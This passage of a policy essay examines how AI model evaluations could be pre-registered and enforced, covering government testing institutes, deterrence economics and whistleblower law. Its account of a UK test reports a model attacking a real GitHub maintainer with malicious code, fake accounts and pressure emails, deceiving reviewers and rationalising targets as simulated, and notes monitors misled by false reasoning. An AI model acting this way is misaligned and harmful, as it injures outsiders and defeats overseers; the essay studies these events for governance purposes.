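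The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models by agreement. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes standards and does not regulate companies. Since the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, its official tasks have included guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception because it enforces a statute, the EU's AI Act. The Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

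Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission require a provider to hand over documents and other information. If these are insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The power to appoint experts is especially useful because someone other than the developer would choose the evaluator, as in the Gujarat trial.

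| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a government department, without its own statute | Part of a standards agency | The AI Act |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory for an evaluation under the Act |
| Can it compel documents? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Can it publish findings? | Yes, within terms agreed with developers | Yes, within terms agreed with developers | Within limits, because the Act protects trade secrets |
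| Can it penalise a developer? | No | No, though the Commerce Department can impose export controls | Yes, through the Commission |

The EU's code of practice explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter requires developers to define in advance what level of risk they will accept, and to always assess four risks, including loss of control over a model. Developers must also give the AI Office a report on each model by its release and keep records of their evaluations for at least ten years afterward.

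The code also requires independent outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Only a few organisations can do this work, so the second exception could apply often.

The code does not require a developer to submit its analysis plan before running a test, but the report must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. In the invented example, where a probe flagged 52 of 2,000 transcripts, five random transcripts would include a flagged one about 12% of the time. A sample of 200 would contain about five flagged ones. But if the developer had already dropped 400 transcripts, it could draw the sample from the other 1,600, and the AI Office would need the original list to notice.

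The Act also applies only to models on the EU market. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September, it was available only to a set of American organisations, so the AI Office probably had no authority over it at first. The Office would also have no authority over a model that a developer used only internally, unless the Commission could show that the model affected a product sold in Europe.

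The institutes also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which nine countries and the EU launched under a different name in November 2024. Its members compare methods and run joint tests. Its guidance for evaluators is only advice, and it has no power to obtain models or documents. It could still help a custodian, because one member could repeat another's analysis.

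### An attack during a British test

In late July 2026, UK AISI was measuring how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks to find a protected piece of data, the "flag". Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, including 43 with Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do.

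On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team contained the incident within about an hour. In 10 of the runs, models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and began looking for another way in. It submitted a change containing malicious code to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The project's maintainer was a real developer with no connection to the test. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target through software the target installs.

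XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 then evaded GitHub's sign-up checks, pressed the maintainer by email to approve the change, and used a fake account to make it look safe. When a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake", pretended to fix them and tried to add the malicious code again, but nobody approved it. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the model had ruled out one method early in the run because it would cause real-world harm, but later reasoned that the consequences were real and carried on.

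Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. That 21% rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would do this in a fresh test, because the runs were not independent. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

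### Where the institute and Anthropic agree and differ

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic both published analyses of the model's behaviour. They wrote the analyses separately but shared findings along the way, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would have been if they had worked in isolation.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) presented the institute's results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the transcript of the attack at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. In long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it about the maintainer.

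With about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers next gave eight models 100 new simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

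Anthropic also replayed the incident. Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Both analyses found that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models compared and that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic had also concluded from its own earlier incidents that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating real targets as simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues concluded the same about this incident.

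The main disagreement is about why the newer models improved. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to training, because the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

The two organisations also emphasised different things about monitoring. Anthropic said the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues warned that a model's false justifications can mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning, and cited Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in a different incident. Both statements may be true, since they concern different safeguards and incidents, but they give readers very different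 impressions of how well Anthropic could catch such a model.

### What a registered plan would have settled

AISI could not have registered a misalignment analysis before the July test, which measured hacking ability. But each organisation could have registered a plan for its replays before running them, in the eleven weeks between AISI's first report and the October analyses.

A registered plan would first have specified which measure to use. The share of runs in which Mythos 5 attacked was 60%, 83% or 100%, depending on whether the researchers used new challenges, replayed the start of the attack or resumed it when it was already under way. The result also depends on what counts as an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the resumed runs into five categories, then combined these into two, counting preparation for an attack as continuing it. This is reasonable, but a developer who wanted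 a lower number could count only completed actions.

The wording of a question changed another result. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked in situations where they answered that it would. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between words and actions. The researchers report both versions. In a clinical trial, they would have had to choose one beforehand as the primary outcome.

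The institute's main analysis of the incident also leaves out GPT-6 Astra, because the model suspected it was in a simulation too often for the institute to trust the results. This resembles the invented example, in which the developer dropped 400 transcripts. The institute behaved much better than that developer, since it announced the exclusion, put the missing results in an appendix and kept the model in the larger evaluation. Still, the exclusion does not fit well with its advice that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believes it is in a simulation. A registered rule, such as excluding any model that states this belief in more than half of its runs, would have shown that the results did not influence the decision.

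The claim of biased reasoning needs a further check. Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' explanations of why the maintainer might be simulated, listed 15 kinds of bad argument, and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used the most. One common argument was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model continue its attack.

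But the maintainer really was human, so arguments that he wasn't would naturally be the bad ones. The researchers could test for bias with a second set of cases in which the maintainer is simulated and the model can finish its task only by treating him as real. If Mythos 5 then made bad arguments that he was real, its reasoning would clearly be biased toward finishing the task. If it kept insisting that people were simulated, the problem would be a fixed belief. A plan could also have required the researchers to draw up their list of bad arguments from one set of answers and count them in another.

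Using an AI model as the judge is a smaller problem. Opus 5, an Anthropic model, ran the institute's simulations and classified the results, including its own. There is no sign that it favoured itself or its developer, but a plan could have required another company's model to classify a random sample of the runs.

A plan could have settled the dispute about training only if it had included an experiment to separate the two explanations, training and awareness of being tested. The organisations could have agreed to build scenarios realistic enough that the newer models rarely suspected a test, and to limit how often suspicion could appear in the models' reasoning. If the models still refused to attack, training would be the better explanation, and if the attacks returned, awareness would be. If suspicion exceeded the limit, both organisations would have to report that they couldn't tell. An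 inconclusive result is quite likely, because realistic simulations are hard to build and AISI is still working on them.

The improvement itself is clear. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, three for each of the 100 challenges. Even if the three runs of each challenge were so similar that they should count as one, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of attempts in such challenges would be about 3%, compared with 60% for Mythos 5.

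### Can a tester judge its own test?

AISI had a reason to blame the model, because AISI was responsible for the conditions that made the attack possible. It allowed open internet access, had no live monitoring built for the test, and had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. According to XenoSpectrum, some of its instructions also wrongly prohibited a network the models needed for the intended solution, and in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with these instructions, the model tried to attack the prohibited route. Obsolete questions why the institute was running such a test without better controls four days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident.

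Anthropic had the opposite incentive. In its first public statement, it said the incident showed the need for a wider discussion of how to evaluate AI agents safely (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

The institute listed all the mistakes above in its August report and acknowledged that its design had partly enabled the behaviour. It argued that the faulty instructions did not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the model misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. The institute also paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had tightened its controls and could resume most of its work. A custodian that also runs dangerous tests may therefore have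 to suspend them for weeks after an accident, perhaps just as a developer is about to release a model.

Its October experiments were less balanced. They tested the model's conduct by varying what Mythos 5 knew about its victim, but they didn't test how much the institute's own errors had contributed to the attacks. An outsider would probably have added runs with a solvable task and a clear instruction to stay inside the simulated network. If those runs had produced almost no attacks, the test design would have been more to blame.

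AISI has arranged for METR to review the incident and is sharing the transcripts. This is a sensible remedy, though METR depends on Anthropic for access to its models. Another government institute could also have repeated the replays. A tester can give a useful account of its own test if someone else has the same evidence and is free to disagree publicly, but it shouldn't be the only judge of whether it followed its own plan.

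### The US government's power to withdraw a model

In June 2026 the US government showed that a state can take a model off the market very quickly. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Jones reports that the department worried users could bypass the models' safeguards. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, and Mythos 5 returned to a limited group of approved American organisations while Fable 5 went on wider release.

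Neither a private evaluator nor AISI could have done this. Even a few weeks off the market is a severe penalty for a company with a new product to sell.

The government has been much less open about how it makes such decisions. An executive order that June also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose its product for weeks may not feel free to refuse access. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported growing concern about the framework's lack of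 transparency. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

A registered analysis, by contrast, lets both the developer and the public find out which result would count as bad news. If a government withdraws a model under criteria it hasn't published, outsiders can't judge whether the evidence justified the decision, or whether the government would have treated another company's model the same way. That doubt is particularly awkward in Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon had given the company an ultimatum in February. There is no public evidence that the quarrel influenced the June decision. But even a fair decision will look political if its criteria are secret, so a custodian with strong powers should have to publish them before a test.

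Secrecy is sometimes justified. If officials find a way around a model's safeguards, publishing it immediately would help attackers. They could keep the method secret until the developer has fixed the fault, but still publish the rule they applied, such as restricting a model if testers defeat its safeguards in more than a certain share of attempts.

### Access that a developer can withhold

About a month after AISI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic for the first time released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute beforehand. Only American organisations had vetted the model. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access, so the government's restrictions may explain the omission better than resentment of the August report. Ruberry describes fears in Britain that reviewing advanced AI would become solely the US government's responsibility.

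The institute did eventually get access to Mythos 5.1, since its October report includes 300 runs with the model. That was early enough for research but too late for a custodian, which has to hold the plan and the test material before release. Like METR, a custodian that relies on voluntary access may also hesitate to publish something that would lose it access to the next model. AISI evidently did not hesitate much in July and August, when it published its findings about Mythos 5 within about a week of discovering the attack. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had also misbehaved in the test, still let the institute test its next major model in September.

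Ministers can also put pressure on an institute's conclusions. The August report said that AISI could not yet be certain when the model had understood that its actions were real. That same week Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, told The Indian Express that the models had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions". Narayan may have meant only that the models had knowingly created false identities, but his statement sounds more certain than the institute did. A minister who has just announced an investment by a developer might instead prefer a milder description of its model.

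Governments want that investment. AISI's parent department signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 about using AI in public services and supporting economic growth. CAISI is tasked with protecting American technology from foreign rules, which is close to working on the industry's behalf. The European Commission also promotes European AI companies, and in November 2025 it proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, though not its own powers over general-purpose models. None of these bodies sells models, but each belongs to a government that wants some of the companies being tested to succeed.

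But a government institute has advantages that private evaluators will struggle to match. AISI was able to read the full reasoning of models from two competing developers and compare them on the same 100 challenges, which neither company could easily have arranged alone. Its staff also agreed rules with Anthropic under which a small group read the unredacted transcripts and a larger group read redacted ones. An institute with this experience of handling secrets could hold sealed plans, test scenarios and even model snapshots.

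Sharing the work among governments would reduce the political risk. A developer could file the same sealed plan with AISI, the AI Office and an institute in a third country, and publish its hash in an open log. If one government lost the plan or quietly agreed to a change, the other two would still have the original. The AI Office could use its legal powers to demand the underlying transcripts of models on the European market, and another institute could re-run the count and publish it. Developers would object, with some reason, to giving three governments their test scenarios, but they could safely give all three the numerical rules.

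## How would a deviation be caught, and how large must the penalty be?

Three governments with copies of the same plan could prove what a developer had promised, but the developer might still break its promise if it expected to get away with it. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* in 1968. On his account, people treat an offence much like any other risky investment, and it stops paying when

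chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose hiding the 52 flags saves the developer in the invented example $200 million, mostly by avoiding a delay. If there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, the penalty must exceed $1 billion, since 20% of $1 billion is $200 million. If the chance is 80%, any penalty above $250 million is enough.

The penalty includes everything the developer loses by being caught, such as fines and lost customers. If a custodian discovers the deviation early enough to stop the release, the developer also loses the $200 million it hoped to save. The penalty on top of that then only needs to exceed $800 million if the chance of detection is 20%, or $50 million if it is 80%.

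Detection deters only if punishment follows. If a custodian detects 80% of deviations but the authorities punish only a quarter of those, the chance of punishment is 20% and the penalty must again exceed $1 billion. American clinical trial sponsors face roughly this situation, because anyone can see that their results are missing but the regulator rarely goes beyond a warning.

Under the formula, a regulator could save money by inspecting rarely and imposing enormous fines, but better detection avoids most of the problems with that approach. If the regulator wrongly punished 2% of honest developers, a $1 billion penalty would cost each honest developer an average of $20 million per plan, compared with $5 million for a $250 million penalty. Officials would probably also hesitate to impose a billion-dollar fine over a disputed exclusion rule. And the manager who dropped the 400 transcripts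 might have left the company before it had to pay.

### What each check can catch

| Check | What it could catch in the example | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the plan with the report | A report on 1,600 transcripts instead of 2,000 | A false statement that the developer analysed all 2,000 |
| Re-running the analysis on deposited transcripts | The 24 flags in the dropped transcripts | Private runs before the deposit |
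| Random checks with new scenarios | A probe or limit that the developer tuned to the original scenarios | Deviations in analyses that nobody selects |
| Reports from insiders | Private runs, and the message that first suggested the exclusion rule | Anything that staff don't notice or are afraid to report |

A custodian can compare every report with its plan, because this takes only hours. Re-running an analysis takes longer, so the custodian might re-run a random fifth of the analyses, the same share used for back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat. If a re-run always exposes a deviation, the chance of detection is 20%.

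The custodian could deter repeated cheating without more random checks by reviewing a developer's earlier analyses whenever it finds a deviation. Suppose a developer hides results in seven analyses and gains $200 million each time, or $1.4 billion in all. If each analysis has a 20% chance of being selected for a check, there is a 79% chance (1 − 0.8^7) that the custodian selects at least one of the seven. If it then finds and penalises all seven, a penalty of about $253 million for each makes the cheating unprofitable. Reviewing earlier analyses would not deter a developer that cheats only once, on its most valuable release, so the custodian should always re-run the analyses behind major releases and any with a result close to the limit.

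Private runs are harder to detect, because they may leave nothing in the deposited files. Suppose ten employees know that the developer tried several probes and kept the one with the cleanest result. If each has an independent 15% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody will is 80%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5%, the overall chance falls to 40%, and the necessary penalty doubles to about $500 million. Colleagues influence one another, so the chances aren't independent, but a company can still weaken the deterrent by frightening its staff.

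Even a government with legal powers may need information from insiders. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September 2026 over its models' attack on Hugging Face, and sued the company in November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office said the scale of such incidents was still unclear because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. The office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

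### Whistleblower protection in California

An employee who comes forward may lose a lot of money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2024 put nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection.

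The California Legislature has since passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which covers developers of the most advanced models. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.

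All employees can report violations of the law, including SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that staff can therefore correct a company's misleading safety statements for the first time, though only by going to the authorities or people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

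If a company retaliates, the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. A court can also order temporary relief, and when deciding whether to, it must consider the effect on other employees who might speak up.

SB 53 might not protect an employee who reported the 400 dropped transcripts as a danger, because 52 flags from a probe are weak evidence of a specific threat to 50 people. The company also wouldn't have to report the flags as a "critical safety incident", because the law's definition excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it.

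The employee would do better to argue that the company had broken SB 53 itself. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that sincerely blamed the flags on test awareness might qualify for this exception. But SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. If the framework had promised to follow registered plans, dropping the transcripts would violate the framework, and any employee could report the violation. A developer that wants its staff to feel safe reporting deviations could add that promise to its framework.

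SB 53's protection for staff who report has several gaps. It does not cover contractors, whom developers often hire to test models; an analysis for the California Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill. Outside evaluators are not protected either, and they are not among the people SB 53 allows staff to report to. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the law does not explicitly protect going public, even when danger is imminent, and that the state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000. A company might worry more about paying damages if the employee sued.

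### The federal bills

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would let employees report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security without waiting for a catastrophe or identifying a broken law. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current federal proposals. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The proposals would stop companies from forcing staff to agree in advance to private arbitration, which keeps disputes out of public view.

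Grassley tried to pass the AI whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would give employees six years to file a claim but would not pay them for reporting misconduct, whereas the US financial regulator sometimes pays whistleblowers. The lack of payment could matter to staff who hold valuable shares, because a lawsuit may restore a lost salary long after they needed it.

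### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, disagree about why it dismissed them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reported that the company's first statement, on 1 October 2026, accused them of mishandling sensitive information, including in work involving an outside evaluation organisation. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

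In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI gave "the way I communicated with METR" as the reason for firing him, offered no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, and called the dismissals "pretextual". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers' letter to the company's safety bodies said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

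Korbak suspected that the real reason was something else. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak described months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, not for contact with evaluators. She said she had once needed this access for work and had not managed to get it removed.

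In a statement of 9 October, printed in full in the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. The company said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond work with an outside evaluator.

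Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published details of the alleged breaches. The two sides may be describing the same conversations, since an employee can consider one part of the job while the company considers it a leak.

SB 53 might not have helped the researchers even if California law governed their contracts. Korbak's internal warnings could qualify for protection if a court accepted that they described a specific danger of catastrophe, but conversations with METR would not qualify by themselves.

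The dismissals may discourage reporting even if OpenAI was entirely justified, because colleagues who don't know which conversations broke the rules will probably avoid similar ones. A registered plan could make those rules clearer by naming the employees who may speak to the evaluator and listing what they may always disclose, such as the number of transcripts, the exclusions and every earlier run of the test. Employees who followed the list would be safe, and a company that dismissed someone for going beyond it could identify the breach.

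### Plans written by interested parties

The developer writes its own plan and hopes for a particular result. *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) models this problem with an analyst, such as a drug company that wants approval, and a decision-maker, such as a regulator that wants to approve only drugs that work. The analyst can hide results but can't falsify the ones it reports. The decision-maker doesn't know which results exist, so the analyst can always claim that a missing experiment never took place.

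In one example, an analyst can run up to ten experiments on a useless treatment and report only the ones it likes. A regulator that takes the report at face value will approve the treatment nearly half the time, instead of the intended 5%. If the regulator requires results from all ten experiments, it will rarely approve any treatment, even one that works, because some of the experiments usually can't be run.

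Kasy and Spiess show that the regulator should let the analyst choose, before seeing the data, any test that keeps wrong approvals below the agreed rate when all the data are available. The regulator then applies that test and assumes the worst about any missing data, so the analyst can never gain by withholding a result. Because the analyst knows which experiments are feasible, it will choose a test it expects to complete.

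In the invented example, the worst assumption is that the probe would have flagged all 400 dropped transcripts. That brings the count to 28 + 400 = 428, far above the limit of 35, so the developer gains nothing by dropping them. A developer can also fail this rule by accident. With the expected 20 flags, it could lose 15 transcripts to crashes and still pass, but losing one more would raise an alarm. Developers should therefore register reserve scenarios and a fixed order for using them to replace crashed runs.

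The model assumes that nobody falsifies data, so a custodian would still need deposited transcripts and re-runs to catch falsification. It also leaves out the work of writing a complicated plan and the value of a good reputation. Concern for its reputation might restrain a company that expects to deal with the same regulator for years.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, ask how strict a test must be if the applicant already knows that its product is bad. In their example, a company can pay $10 million for a trial that approves 5% of useless drugs. If approval brings $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it won't run it. If approval brings $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average, so it will. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and the trial approves 80% of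 effective drugs, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless.

The chance of wrongly approving a useless product must be lower than the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) notes that Tetenov used this ratio in 2016 to limit false positives.

Bates and colleagues also propose tying the permitted profit to the strength of the evidence. They score the evidence with an e-value, a measure that averages at most 1 when the drug is useless, and cap the company's profit at the cost of the trial times the score. A $10 million trial with a score of 30 would allow up to $300 million. A company with a useless drug could expect to earn no more than the $10 million it had spent, so it would have no reason to apply. An AI regulator could adapt this by allowing a small release after modest evidence of safety and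 a wider one after stronger evidence. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the approach to experiments that change as results come in, which is common in AI testing.

AI tests are much cheaper than clinical trials, so a developer has more reason to submit a model it knows is misaligned and hope it passes. If a test costs $1 million and the release is worth $200 million, the developer will take the test unless the chance of passing is below 0.5%. Even a test that catches 94% of misaligned models leaves a 6% chance of passing, worth $12 million on average. A strict test is therefore not enough, and the developer should also face a penalty for hiding what it already knew.

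### When silence counts as bad news

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained how companies might disclose bad results without anyone forcing them to. Suppose that many developers run the same test and their results are spread evenly between 0 and 100 flags. If customers assume that a silent developer has 50 flags, the average, every developer with fewer will publish. The silent ones then average 75, so those with fewer than 75 publish too. This continues until only the developers with the very worst results stay silent, and customers can infer from a developer's silence that its results are among the worst.

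The argument works only if outsiders know that there is something to disclose. Suppose 50 of 100 developers run the test, 10 of them get a bad result and hide it, and the other 40 publish their good results. Of the 60 silent developers, 50 never ran the test, so the chance that a silent developer is hiding a bad result is only 17%. With the same rate of bad results, that chance would be 64% if 90 developers ran the test and 100% if all of them did.

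A registry that lists each test in advance has the same effect, because the developer can't claim that the test never existed. The developer may still have an innocent reason for silence, such as protecting a trade secret, and outsiders who can't check will give it the benefit of the doubt. The registry could remove this excuse by requiring every developer to publish a few harmless facts, such as whether the count exceeded the limit.

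Market pressure also requires that disclosures be verifiable and that customers care about them. A business choosing between models may worry more about price than about 52 flags, so the pressure could remain weak even if every result were public.

### Vague plans and tests that nobody runs

Penalties could also lead developers to make vaguer commitments. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own safety framework can face a penalty, so its lawyers have a reason to avoid precise wording. A lawyer might replace "more than 35 flags counts as evidence of deception" with "an elevated number of flags will prompt further review", which is almost impossible to violate.

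A custodian can refuse to register any plan without a fixed decision rule. Clinical trials have a similar standard. *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (2019) discusses guidance that researchers should fully specify their statistical model, including how early results might change it. The custodian could also publish default terms to cover anything the developer leaves unclear, so that developers would gain nothing from being vague. For example, if a plan doesn't give a limit, the default could be three standard deviations above chance, which is 33 flags for 2,000 transcripts.

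However, no plan can cover everything. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) mentions a project whose researchers registered ten additional plans, totalling 368 pages, to explore new outcomes in later papers. It also considers researchers who learn from the data that another analysis would be better and report both the planned estimate and the new one. A developer could report both without penalty, as long as the registered analysis still determined whether there was an alarm.

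A developer that avoids testing altogether is harder to deal with. A company can't hide a result it never obtained, and knowing about a problem can hurt it in court. In California's lawsuit, for example, Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. Whatever the merits of that case, a cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safer not to look for such dangers.

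If penalties apply only to hidden results, a developer can save money by skipping a registered test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test will find a problem and cause a $200 million delay. Running it then costs the developer $20 million on average, plus the small cost of the test itself. A developer that has already seen worrying signs, and thinks the chance of a bad result is 60%, saves $120 million on average by skipping the test.

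The best response is to require developers to test. Everyone can see when a required result is missing, so the chance of detection is close to 100% and the penalty need not be much larger than what a developer saves by skipping the test. That saving could approach $200 million for a developer that is almost certain its model will fail, so the simplest rule would be to forbid release until the result is in the registry. For models used only inside the company, the requirement would have to apply before internal use begins, and outsiders would find violations harder to detect.

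SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but gives them much freedom to choose the tests. The draft Great American AI Act, which two House members released in June, would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A testing requirement would also need to specify how sensitive the tests must be.

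Penalties should apply to concealment and missing tests, never to a bad result. The developer with 52 flags will already lose money if it delays its release, and a fine for the result would give it another reason to hide the count. SB 53 mostly follows this principle. Its penalties cover false statements, missing reports and broken commitments, so a developer that follows its framework does not violate the law merely by finding and reporting an alarming result.

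Early disclosure should also reduce the penalty. Suppose a developer discovers after a release that its team secretly dropped the 400 transcripts. Correcting the report and retesting the model would cost $120 million. With a 20% chance of detection and a $1 billion penalty, staying silent would cost $200 million on average. Coming forward would therefore save the developer money only if the reduced penalty were less than $80 million.

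The discount for confessing has to end before the custodian announces which analyses it will check. Otherwise a developer could hide every bad result and confess only when the custodian selected that analysis. The developer would then face a 20% chance of paying the reduced penalty of $80 million plus $120 million for the correction. That is an average cost of $40 million, far less than the $200 million it would save by cheating.

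A duty to test can't cover problems that nobody has thought to test for, and a company that fears the consequences of what its researchers might find could stop paying them to explore. A custodian could reduce that fear by promising not to penalise a developer for an unexpected finding if the developer reports it within, say, two weeks and registers a follow-up test. The promise should cover the finding but not any earlier deviation that it exposes.

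## Which sanctions and rewards exist now?

In the invented example, a penalty of $250 million to $1 billion would be needed to stop the developer from hiding its 52 flags, depending on the chance of detection. The American laws written for AI developers set much lower maximum penalties. Most of them also punish false statements or breaches of a published policy, and a developer can explain away an alarming result without committing either.

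### Three ways to report the 52 flags

Suppose the developer drops the 400 transcripts and has to decide what to publish. In a false report, it claims to have analysed all 2,000 transcripts and found 28 flags. In a partial report, it says it found 28 flags in 1,600 transcripts and doesn't mention the 400 it excluded. In a candid report, it discloses all 52 flags, explains that it excluded transcripts in which the model suspected a test, and concludes that there is no evidence of deception.

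Nearly every law discussed here could cover the false report. Most could also cover the partial report, because a true statement can mislead by leaving things out. The candid report is much harder to punish because its facts are all true and its conclusion is an opinion about ambiguous evidence. An enforcer would usually have to prove that the developer didn't believe the conclusion, but a developer with $200 million at stake may sincerely believe it.

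If the developer had promised to follow a registered plan, a court could ask whether it kept the promise, which is much easier to prove than whether it was sincere. But the court could do this only if a law made the promise binding.

| Law | Conduct that triggers it | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Use by early December 2026 | Does it reach the candid report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
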